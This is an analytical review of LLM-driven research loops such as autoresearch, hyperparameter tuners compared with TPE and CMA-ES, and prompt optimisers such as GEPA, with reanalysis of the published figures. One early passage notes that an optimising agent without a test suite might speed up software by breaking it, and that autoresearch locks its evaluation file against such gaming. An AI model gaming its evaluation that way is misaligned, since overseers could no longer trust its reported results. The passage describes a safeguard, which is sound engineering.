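Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried autoresearch on a model trained on internal company data. He wrote on X that it ran 37 experiments overnight and produced a 19% gain. It isn't clear what improved by 19%. Kahn calls it a performance gain and says the agent had instructions to improve both quality and speed, while Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch* describes it as an improvement in validation scores. The size of the gain also depends on how well the model was tuned beforehand. The figure is an executive's account of one night, so it is weak evidence of what another company should expect.

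The share of changes that agents keep varies a lot between users, probably for the same reason. Karpathy's agent kept about 3% of its changes to code he had already tuned. VentureBeat describes a user's overnight run on a Mac mini in which 7 of 35 experiments (20%) succeeded.

The same loop works outside model training if a program can measure the result. Lütke used a variant to speed up existing software, with a script that ran the test suite and a speed benchmark on each attempt. Willison counts 93 commits from around 120 experiments. One commit replaced a text-searching routine, which alone cut template parsing time by about 12%. Without the test suite, breaking the software might be the quickest way to make it faster. Autoresearch locks its evaluation file to prevent the same kind of problem.

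### Which changes to accept

Autoresearch accepts a change only if the score improves. This is greedy hill climbing, and like CMA-ES it can get stuck at a point that is only the best nearby. Simulated annealing gets around this by sometimes accepting a worse result, with probability

P(accept) = exp((M(θ′) − M(θ)) / T)

where M(θ) is the current score, M(θ′) is the score after the proposed change, and higher scores are better. The temperature T falls from round to round, so the search becomes stricter. In one of Li's experiments, T started at 0.054 and shrank by 30% each round. A change that got one more of the 114 validation cases wrong had an 85% chance of acceptance in the first round and about 51% in the fifth. Population methods take another route and develop many candidates side by side.

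These devices date from a time when proposals were more or less random. Li tested whether they still help when a language model makes the proposals. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, read training logs and validation results but never the test data. Each search ended after two consecutive rounds without improvement. The table gives test results for the greedy version, averaged over three searches per task. The last task uses AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

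| Task | Start | Greedy agent | Best conventional result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write rules to classify breast tumours | 86.0% | 95.9%, about 3 rounds | 96.0%, decision tree |
| Tune 16 settings of an image classifier | 84.5% | 85.2%, about 8 trials | 85.5%, random search, 30 trials |
| Tune 8 settings for fine-tuning a language model | 89.5% | 92.4%, about 9 trials | 92.2%, TPE, 20 trials |
| Tune 12 settings of XGBoost, a tree-based method, on census data | 0.9297 | 0.9314, about 13 trials | 0.9317, CMA-ES, 50 trials |

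Li's headline figures overstate the agent's typical performance because they come from the best of three searches. On average, the agent came out ahead on only one of the four tasks, by about two sentences in a test set of 872. Its main advantage was that it needed far fewer trials. It also avoided very poor configurations. On the image classifier, 60% of the random configurations scored below 15% accuracy, while none of the agent's did.

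Annealing didn't improve on greedy acceptance in either of the two tasks where Li tried it. On the tumour rules, it averaged 94.1% and took twice as many rounds. On the census data, it scored 0.9313 and took 28 trials, compared with 13 for greedy acceptance. Li also ran three proposers in parallel on the census data, each told to explore a different region. They scored 0.9313 too, using 33 trials. This is the closest the study comes to testing a population method, which keeps and recombines many candidates, so it doesn't show how well one would work.

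According to Li, a language model proposes configurations from a narrow, conventional region that it learned in training, and this region has only one peak. Annealing therefore has no valley to cross, and parallel copies of the same model reach the same place whatever their instructions. Consistent with this, two of the three searches on the image classifier finished with identical values for all 16 settings, and in every task most of the improvement came in the first round. But the narrow region can exclude better configurations. On the census data, CMA-ES found its slightly better score with an unusual combination of settings that no version of the agent proposed.

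The third search on the image classifier fits the explanation less well. It kept the original optimiser while the other two switched, and it finished at 84.1%, slightly below where it started. It seems to have got stuck in a way that annealing could help with, but Li didn't try annealing on this task. Restarting the search might also have worked, and it is easier to set up.

The differences between acceptance rules are also tiny. Li warns that three searches per condition cannot separate differences below about 0.005, and on the census data the starting configuration and CMA-ES are only 0.002 apart. On the tumour data, greedy acceptance beat annealing by about two patients out of 114. The study therefore gives no good reason to think annealing is worse, but annealing used two to three times as many trials for no visible benefit. Someone building such a loop can reasonably start with greedy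 acceptance and add to it only if repeated searches give very different results. Li counts trials but not the cost of running the language model, which could easily exceed the savings from fewer trials when each takes only seconds. Because the data sets are well known, Li also cannot tell whether the model worked out good settings or remembered them.

Li also compared the full agent, which reads logs, with a stripped-down tuner that saw only the ten best past configurations and their scores. In the census data, one class is about three times as common as the other, and XGBoost has a setting to correct for that. The stripped-down tuner left it close to 1, which means almost no correction, in all three searches. The full agent detected the imbalance in its validation results and set the value to between 3 and 4. The gain in AUC was only 0.0011, too small to matter much by Li's own standard,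 but the two tuners differed in the same way every time.

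## Choosing between a language model and a search algorithm

In March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues made the comparison missing from Karpathy's two-day run by testing nine tuners on autoresearch's five-minute training task. The four classical tuners were random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a random forest instead of a Gaussian process. The four that relied on a language model were two versions of LLAMBO, Karpathy's code-editing agent, and an agent that chose values for the 14 listed settings. The ninth, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. Every tuner ran three 24-hour searches from Karpathy's defaults, which score about 0.991 bits per byte.

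The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues also tried code editing and Centaur with stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average best score, the standard deviation between searches, and the share of trials that ran out of memory.

| Tuner | Bits per byte | Standard deviation | Out of memory |
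|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editing, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
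| LLAMBO, library version | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
| Choosing among 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

### A difference of 0.0002

Ferreira and colleagues write that code editing with Opus 4.6 "still falls short of TPE". The difference is 0.0002 bits per byte. With three searches for each tuner, the standard error of that difference is

√((0.0019² + 0.0027²) / 3) ≈ 0.0019

The gap is about a tenth of its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show which tuner is better. Confirming a true difference this small would take more than a thousand 24-hour searches with each tuner.

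The larger differences are much less likely to be due to chance. TPE beat random search by about six standard errors, and it beat the agent that chose among the 14 settings by about twelve. However, Ferreira and colleagues report results for that agent only with Qwen models, and they switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which it reasons before it answers. The result is good evidence against giving a fixed list of settings to a mid-sized model that answers without reasoning first, but it is weak evidence about how a stronger model would do with the same list.

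The comparison also leaves out the cost of running the language models. A search with Opus 4.6 took about 300 trials, and the model had to write the complete training script in each one. TPE's proposals cost almost nothing, so TPE is the better choice if the two reach the same score.

### Crashes and past trials

Ferreira and colleagues argue that small and mid-sized language models fail to keep track of past trials. Their main evidence is how often trials ran out of memory. The published version of LLAMBO crashed this way on 48% of its trials, compared with 11% for TPE. Its rate was not much lower than random search's, although its prompts included the earlier crashes. The library version of LLAMBO crashed on 61%, but this is weaker evidence of poor tracking because that version hides failed trials from the model when the model predicts scores.

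The agent that chose among the 14 settings had the opposite problem. It almost never crashed because it changed the settings very little from one proposal to the next. The average distance between its consecutive proposals was about a seventh of TPE's, and it finished barely ahead of the defaults.

The paper's claim that avoiding crashes matters more than varied proposals needs some qualification. SMAC crashed on 36% of its trials and still came close to TPE. Crashes also take little time, so random search completed about 250 working trials per search out of 568, compared with about 280 out of 317 for TPE. Most of random search's disadvantage therefore probably came from the hyperparameter values it tried in its working trials.

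Stronger models more often write code that fits in memory. When models edited code, 19% of trials crashed with a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 12% with the 27-billion-parameter one and 5% with Opus 4.6. The smallest model's edits did not improve on the defaults.

### Centaur, a hybrid

Centaur shows the language model the centre, step size and covariance matrix of CMA-ES's probability cloud, which reflect the results so far. Each trial goes as follows:

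1. CMA-ES draws a configuration from its cloud.
2. On 30% of trials, chosen at random, the language model receives that configuration, the three quantities that describe the cloud, the five best configurations so far and the last 20 trials. It may replace the configuration with its own.
3. The small model trains for five minutes and gets a score.
4. CMA-ES updates its cloud from the score, even if the configuration came from the language model.

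The 27-billion-parameter model replaced every proposal it was given. In one case, it raised a learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3 and switched every layer to short-range attention, which needs less memory. It rounded batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware.

Centaur with Opus 4.6 reached the best average, 0.9739. Its lead over TPE is 0.0029, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is promising but not conclusive with three searches each. Ferreira and colleagues also say that an 0.8-billion-parameter model is enough for Centaur to beat every classical method, but that version scored 0.9766, a lead of only 0.0002 over TPE and so another tie. There is better evidence that Centaur is consistent. Its scores varied much less between searches than those of CMA-ES alone, which helps anyone who can run only one search.

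Letting the language model propose 80% of trials worsened the average to 0.9849 with the small Qwen model and to 0.9902 with the larger one, about where the agent without CMA-ES had finished. Shares between 10% and 50% all gave averages between 0.9744 and 0.9768. Most of these figures are based on two searches each, and they show no clear trend, so the best share within that range is unclear.

It is less clear how the language model helps. In one search that Ferreira and colleagues examined, it proposed 88 of 275 trials (32%) but produced only 6 of the 24 new best scores (25%), so its proposals were no more likely than those of CMA-ES to beat the previous best. They may have helped indirectly, by shifting CMA-ES's sampling towards better regions.

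*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives control to a language model agent, Sara, which runs a Bayesian optimisation program as a tool. Sara can inspect the program's predictions, accept or override a proposal, narrow a range, or change the goal partway through. The paper reports substantially better results than Centaur's. Without prior knowledge of the problem, Sara only matched standard Bayesian optimisation, but it outperformed the standard method when given a plain-language description of the problem. This suggests that a hybrid is most useful when somebody has knowledge to give it.

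### When there are only a few trials

A 24-hour search on autoresearch allows about 300 trials, which gives a search algorithm plenty to learn from. Many users can afford only a handful. Huai and colleagues tested that case with AgentHPOBench, published in July 2026. It has 30 tasks, each built from a different machine-learning repository, and a tuner gets five attempts at each. An attempt uses about a tenth of the original training budget. The score is

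(result − default) / (published result − default)

with limits at −1 and 1, so that 0 means no better than the default configuration and 1 means as good as the published result.

On one task, classifying scientific papers in a citation network, the default gives 83.5% accuracy and the published result is 85.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first changed several settings at once and got 82.2%, a score of about −0.8. It then went back to the default but changed the learning rate, which gave 83.8%. On the third attempt it added residual connections, which let information skip layers, and reached 85.2%, for a full score of 1. It kept that configuration for the last two attempts.

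The main results use only the fifth attempt. An appendix gives the best of the five, and the ranking changes a lot.

| Tuner | Last attempt | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 0.291 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.325 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.298 |

Random search's fifth attempt is one random configuration, so scoring only that attempt ignores the other four. A language model can repeat its best configuration when it has no new one to propose, as Sonnet did, which keeps its score from falling. When each method is scored on its best of five attempts, random search beats every open-weight model that Huai and colleagues ran locally. GPT-5.5's lead over random search shrinks to 0.022 (95% interval −0.116 to 0.156), so the two are indistinguishable.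 Sonnet still leads random search by 0.144, but this rests on a single run of Sonnet.

For ordinary tuning, the best attempt is the right one to score, because people keep a log and use the best settings they found. Scoring the last attempt makes sense when every change takes effect immediately, as when an agent adjusts a running system and nobody is there to restore an earlier version, or when researchers want to know whether an agent keeps its gains. But scoring the best of five attempts overstates the performance of tuners whose results vary widely, probably random search most of all, because some high scores are luck and AgentHPOBench has no hidden test set to correct for that.

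Language models have done much better in another test with few trials. Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, tuned 12 settings for adapting neural operators, networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, 20 trials, the same number as TPE and random search. The model beat random search in all 36 runs and TPE in 35. Its typical test error was between 11% and 62% lower than TPE's, depending on the task. The result shows that search algorithms do not always win when the list of settings is fixed.

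The model had a head start because its first proposal, made before it had any results, typically beat about 92% of random configurations. It also responded to results. Its next proposal changed when Chan and Mora Jimenez shuffled the scores among past configurations, whereas rewriting the same scores in another notation had no comparable effect. They point out that a response to feedback isn't necessarily sensible. Still, stronger models that reason before answering may not share the failure to track past trials that Ferreira and colleagues saw in Qwen. TPE was still improving at trial 20 in several runs, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

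A good default could supply some of the same head start without a language model. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Haiku with classical search algorithms for tuning classifiers on eight tabular datasets. Haiku's search started from a fixed default, scored before the program had called the model. This put it well ahead of the classical searches at the start, with 88.7% accuracy in cross-validation compared with 83.7% for random search. When random search received the same default, Haiku's lead was 0.2 percentage points after two evaluations and gone after five. After twelve, Haiku was 0.37 points behind. On test data, Haiku's configurations were no better than the default.

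Tuning helped much on only one of the eight datasets, a task of recognising vehicles from their outlines. The default settings scored 73.5% on test data there, and random search reached 82.4%. Haiku stayed near the default, while the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, reached 82.0%, though each of their proposals cost much more than one from random search.

In the neural-operator study, none of the tuners started from a default configuration. TPE tried random configurations in its first five trials, so a sensible starting point would probably have helped it. The lack of one is unlikely to explain the whole gap between TPE and the language model, because on the hardest task TPE's error after 20 trials was still more than twice the language model's.

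### When the tuner may change the code

Newer models gain a lot from going beyond a fixed list of settings. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used autoresearch to test Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. The tuner had to reduce the model's resource use in one of nine ways, such as using fewer parameters or less memory, rather than lower the loss, which only had to stay below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search had 100 trials of up to ten minutes. TPE searched a fixed list, while the agents edited code.

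TPE came last overall among the seven tuners in the Opus 5 comparison. It cut the model from 50.3 million parameters to 26.4 million, while Opus 5 reached 15.2 million with a simple loop that tried one edit at a time and kept what helped. The memory needed for each active request fell from 33,790 KiB to 17,790 KiB with TPE and to 1 KiB with Opus 5 using the same loop. Savings that large require a different design, which TPE could not produce by choosing values from its list.

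So the comparison was mainly between search spaces. TPE's list was designed for lowering the loss, and nobody extended it for the new goals. The results don't show whether Opus 5 would beat TPE on the original task. Even a strong model can lose to TPE. In one of its set-ups, GPT-6 Astra finished with 27.3 million parameters, slightly worse than TPE.

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) tried to measure how much the choice of architecture affects scores. Agents running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and the other settings explained 6%. On a second dataset, architecture explained 75%.

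These percentages depend heavily on which configurations the agents tried. One of the pretrained networks that could process the video never exceeded an average precision of 0.556, while the best reached 0.9245. A few scores that low make the architecture's share very large. Someone who already has a suitable network could still gain more from tuning the learning rate than from changing the architecture again.

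The architectures also came from a list of 120 combinations, which TPE could have searched too. The fairest baseline is random search over the same options, which reached 0.965 after 50 trials, against 0.985 for the agents. These figures need some caution because they come from a separate convergence analysis and don't match the paper's reported best result of 0.9245. Random search and TPE did slightly better than the agents when they drew from the pool of experiments the agents had completed, but the agents had already filled that pool with good choices. Much of the campaign's progress came from fixing four infrastructure bugs.

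*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a language model kept its first architecture and used 160 evaluations to tune only the training recipe. The tuning improved results on all six tasks, but a search over architectures improved them far more on five of the six.

When a language model writes new code, a good design can fail because its parameters are badly set. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a language model wrote optimisation algorithms. Algorithms with momentum overshot at their default values, so the loop discarded them. When CMA-ES tuned each new algorithm before it was evaluated, similar algorithms worked, and the final loss fell by up to many orders of magnitude. The test functions had only two dimensions, so gains of that size should not be expected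 in training a language model. But an agent that tries each new architecture only once, at the old learning rate, also risks rejecting good designs.

*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. Claude Opus 4.8 writes alternative versions of each part of a model, such as its preprocessing or its optimiser. The choice among these versions becomes another setting, and TPE searches over all the settings together. Opus wrote about 60 alternatives for a simple neural network. It wrote the alternatives once per type of model, at a cost of about $10, without seeing the datasets on which TPE would later use them.

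On 45 datasets, the larger search spaces improved results by 0.6% on average with the same number of trials. The gain was 2.0% on small and medium regression datasets. RealMLP, a network whose developers had already tuned its defaults across many datasets, gained almost nothing and got 0.8% worse on the larger classification tasks. The best combination was different for each of the 18 regression datasets examined in detail. TPE can pick a new combination for each dataset, which an agent looking for one best edit would not do.

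Sergazinov and colleagues also ran an autoresearch loop on four of the datasets, with 50 trials each. It cost $20 to $50 per dataset and finished 0.1% behind ordinary tuning with TPE, while the larger search space finished 1.3% ahead. Four datasets are too few for a precise figure, but the larger search space was cheaper and did better. Its drawbacks are that some alternatives slow training, by a factor of up to 2.4 for a typical run, and that somebody has to check the generated code for bugs.

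### A rule of choice

In most cases, the choice depends on how many trials can be run and how open-ended the search space is. The boundaries in the table are approximate because the experiments behind them used different tasks and models.

| Trials | Fixed list of settings | Code open to change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 20 | Try a good default, then a strong language model's proposals | Let a language model edit the code, and keep the best version |
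| About 20 to 100 | Start TPE from the default and a few of the model's proposals | Let the model write alternatives and TPE choose among them |
| More than 100 | Use TPE, or a hybrid in which the model proposes 10% to 30% of trials | Do the same, and tune each major new design before judging it |

The middle row is partly a guess, since none of these studies started TPE from a language model's proposals. The combination is easy to try, however, because LLMTuna, a language-model tuner released with *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), follows the interface of Optuna, a standard library for TPE. In both, one call suggests a configuration and another records its score, so an engineer can run both tuners on the same problem with little extra work.

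The cost of a trial can be a reason to go against the table's advice. The language model in the autoresearch loop on tabular data cost $20 to $50 for 50 trials, or $0.40 to $1 per trial. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, a five-minute trial costs $0.25 without the language model, so TPE could run roughly three to five trials for the price of one with the agent. A one-hour trial on eight such GPUs costs $24, so the agent adds at most about 4% and pays for itself if it saves one trial in 20.

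## Optimising the prompts a finished model is given

A language model can tune deployment prompts as well as hyperparameters. Someone supplies examples of the task, a way to score the outputs and a starting prompt, which may be a single sentence. A language model then proposes rewrites, and the optimiser looks for the prompt π with the highest average score over N examples:

S(π) = (1/N) Σ μ(Φ(xᵢ; π), mᵢ)

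Here Φ(xᵢ; π) is the system's output on input xᵢ when it runs with prompt π, mᵢ is the information needed for scoring, such as the right answer, and μ is a score between 0 and 1. A rollout is one scored run on one example, and the budget is usually a number of rollouts.

Researchers split the examples into training, validation and test sets, as in hyperparameter tuning, and the model that writes the prompts reads only the training examples. These sets are often small. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used 150 training, 300 validation and 300 test questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles.

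### From APE to MIPROv2

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a program that has a language model write many candidate instructions and keeps the one that scores best. APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another.

APE's successors generate candidate prompts in different ways. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) gives a short history. OPRO (2023) shows the language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. Promptbreeder (2023) evolves a population of prompts together with the instructions for mutating them. MIPROv2 (2024) handles systems with several prompts and also chooses demonstrations (worked examples placed in the prompt). In the version that Agrawal and colleagues ran, it first collects 18 candidate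 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations, then uses TPE to search these fixed lists for the best combination.

### How GEPA works

TPE learns from scores alone, and a score carries little information. If a model writes a program that doesn't compile, the score is 0, while the compiler's message names the faulty line. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), released in July 2025, gives such messages to the model that rewrites the prompt. It keeps a pool of candidates, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and repeats these steps:

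1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and runs it on a small batch of training examples, three in the original experiments. It records the whole trace: the inputs, the model's reasoning, any tool calls and the outputs.
2. A language model reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback. It works out in words what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three examples and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
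4. If the score has improved, GEPA runs the new prompt on the full validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. If the system has several prompts, GEPA rotates through them, using one each time it runs step 2.

In the HotpotQA system, for example, one prompt writes a second search query after the first search returns documents. GEPA expanded this prompt from a single line, which asked for a query given the question and a summary of those documents, to about a page of instructions. Under the new instructions, the query should target what the first search missed and should not paraphrase the question. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region.

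A test on three examples is weak evidence that a rewrite is better. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) followed 458 rewrites that had passed such a test. On full validation, 233 beat the prompt they came from, 54 tied and 171 did worse. The full validation in step 4 catches the worse rewrites, but it uses most of GEPA's rollouts.

The choice of candidate in step 1 is what the "Pareto" in the name refers to. GEPA keeps building on every prompt that has the best score on at least one validation example, unless another prompt is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. Suppose a shop has three prompts for its customer-service model and three validation examples:

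| | Refund request | Late parcel | Two orders in one message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Prompt B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Prompt C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Prompt A scores highest on two examples and prompt C on one, so GEPA picks A for the next rewrite with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. It never picks B, although B's average is higher than C's. Prompt C probably contains a useful rule about messages with two orders, and a rewrite of C can keep that rule while fixing the rest. A search that always rewrote the prompt with the best average would rewrite only A.

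GEPA can also merge two candidates that share an ancestor but have improvements in different prompts. If one has a better prompt for writing queries and the other a better prompt for summarising, the merged system gets both. Merging raised the average score slightly with GPT-4.1 Mini, from 65.2 to 66.4, and lowered it with the smaller Qwen3 8B, from 54.9 to 52.4.

### Results against GRPO and MIPROv2

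Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights. The table gives test scores in percent for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, multi-article questions | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
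| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, keeping personal data private | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task, about six times GEPA's average. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That figure excludes the roughly 2,900 other rollouts GEPA used on the task. GRPO scored higher on AIME, and on LiveBench-Math the two methods differed by less than one question in a test set of about 123.

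GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts, so little that better settings might have improved the result. Agrawal and colleagues tried several learning rates by hand, and in most runs they trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. When they trained all the weights on a version of HoVer, the gap between GEPA and GRPO was similar. The results are good evidence that GEPA gets more from a few thousand rollouts, but they don't show how well GRPO could do with careful tuning.

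GPT-4.1 Mini's weights are not public, so the comparison on that model covered only prompt optimisers. The average score rose from 53.0 to 58.7 with MIPROv2 and to 65.2 with GEPA, on nearly equal budgets. GEPA's runs on all six tasks cost $86 in total.

Some of these differences shrink when the tests are repeated. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) evaluated each of the published prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini five times. On IFBench, GEPA with merging had led MIPROv2 by 6.8 points in the original paper (55.95% to 49.15%), but its average lead over the five runs was 0.1 points (51.7% to 51.6%).

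### Simpler and cheaper successors

Dumitrescu and colleagues also question whether prompt optimisation needs a pool of candidates. Their optimiser, ReAPO, is an agent that improves one prompt at a time. In each round it runs the system on the whole training set, reads up to 15 of the worst failures, rewrites the prompt and usually reverts the change if the score falls. ReAPO matched or beat GEPA on most of the six public tasks, using between a seventh and a half as many rollouts. On AIME, with GPT-5 writing the prompts, ReAPO scored 54.0% and GEPA 44.7%, and the 95% intervals don't overlap.

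This seems to contradict an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, in which GEPA gained 12.4 points on four tasks with its usual selection rule but only 6.1 when it always rewrote the best prompt so far. But that experiment used Qwen3 8B and showed the rewriting model three examples at a time. A stronger model shown 15 failures is less likely to write a rule that fits only a few cases, so it probably gets stuck less often. In Li's tests of acceptance rules for hyperparameters, greedy acceptance was also enough when a strong model made the proposals.

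Other successors keep GEPA's pool and save rollouts in other parts of the process. AdaGEPA swaps one of the three examples for one that targets a known weakness of the current prompt. In a first study on tracking what customers want in a dialogue, it finished the budget 2.5 points ahead of GEPA. In a larger repeat with ten pairs of runs, it was ahead halfway through, but the final scores were nearly equal (55.33 and 55.35). *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) cuts full validations from 30 to 20, and its variants together lead on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, though counting several variants as one method somewhat overstates their performance. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, use each failure both to revise the prompt and to decide what new training examples to write for later rounds. Their method gained 16.5 points over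 the starting prompts across eight benchmarks.

### Comparisons with hand-written prompts

Most of these papers compare optimisers with each other or with a bare starting prompt. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) also includes a prompt that a person wrote using standard prompt-engineering practice. The study tested two models that reason before they answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on 250 competition problems from MATH-500 and 500 HotpotQA questions. GEPA used Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite the prompts. The mathematics scores are the share of exact matches, and the HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the right answer. The p-values compare each prompt with the one-line starting prompt.

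| Task and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 0.852 | 0.908 (p = 0.005) | 0.872 (p = 0.31) |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 0.828 | 0.904 (p = 0.0002) | 0.868 (p = 0.03) |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 0.815 | 0.809 (p = 0.54) | 0.794 (p = 0.004) |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.822 (same prompt) | 0.797 (p = 0.002) |

On MATH-500, GEPA's prompt solved nine more problems than the hand-written one with each model. The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the p-values in the table suggest. For DeepSeek, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), the score tested also counts format and reliability, and the p-value was not corrected for the number of tests. In an earlier run of the Qwen experiment, which had many more failed calls, GEPA's prompt led by five problems.

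On HotpotQA, leaving the starting prompt unchanged worked best. GEPA found no better prompt for Qwen and returned the original, while the hand-written prompt made both models worse. An optimiser that checks its rewrites on validation data can return the original if none of them improves on it, but a person who writes a longer prompt without testing it will not notice the damage. The person in this study had no chance to test, because Giummarra and colleagues used the hand-written prompt as it stood. GEPA had more than 400 scored attempts on the mathematics and 1,220 on HotpotQA. The study therefore compares an automated search with ordinary practice, and an engineer who could also test and revise would probably do better.

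*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) tested whether GEPA could improve a prompt that people had already revised. In the paper's system, GPT-4o proposes a call to a software tool, and a second model, GPT-5 mini, reviews the call before it runs. Starting from the hand-written reviewer prompt, GEPA raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.5% on requests that some tool could serve, and from 87.6% to 90.4% on requests that no tool could serve, where the right response is to make no call. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens.

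On a harder set of requests contributed by users, only part of the gain remained. Accuracy on requests that no tool could serve rose from 80.8% to 83.6%, but on the others it fell from 78.9% to 78.5%, below the 79.2% that GPT-4o reached without a reviewer. GEPA's final prompt was also partly human work, because it kept a rule that people had discovered. The reviewer used to reject correct tool calls because they came without an explanation for the user, and an explicit instruction not to do so had reduced needless extra reviews from 23% of cases to 8%.

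Optimisation also needs examples that can be scored. Sen, who helped to develop GEPA, tuned the system prompt of the KISS Sorcar coding assistant by hand, drawing on long experience of how it behaved. This may well be sensible for a general assistant, because no single set of scored examples covers everything its users want.

### Where the gain comes from

Giummarra and colleagues checked every MATH-500 problem on which DeepSeek's result changed. GEPA's prompt fixed 18 answers and broke 4. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously reached its 4,096-token limit without answering, and the new prompt told it to output only the final answer. In the other 6, the old answer was mathematically right but in a form the scoring program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case where the new prompt demonstrably corrected faulty mathematics. A user who needs complete answers in a fixed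 form still benefits, but the rise from 0.852 to 0.908 doesn't mean that the model got better at mathematics. They didn't do the same check for Qwen, so the source of its gain is unclear.

Optimised prompts can also improve results by getting the model to reason in writing. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer HotpotQA questions with only a JSON object (a fixed machine-readable format). It got 19% exactly right, and 54% with GEPA's prompts. Many of its replies with GEPA's prompts began with reasoning, although the prompt still asked for JSON only. Han and Kim did not test the effect of reasoning separately, but it would explain why GEPA helped so much here and not at all in the study by Giummarra and colleagues. DeepSeek already reasons before it answers, and it got 67% exactly right with a one-line prompt.

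The reasoning caused problems that the score mostly did not reflect. Replies were limited to 200 tokens, and 27.5% of those under GEPA's prompts were cut off before giving an answer. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens eliminated this problem and increased exact matches to 62%. MIPROv2, which had trailed GEPA under the short limit, then scored slightly higher, at 64%. A program that accepts only pure JSON would still reject many of the replies. When Han and Kim gave zero points to any output that broke a stated requirement, strictly valid replies under GEPA rose from 19% to 74%, but exact matches fell from 54% to 47%, both under the short limit. Engineers who care about the format therefore have reason to include it in the score.

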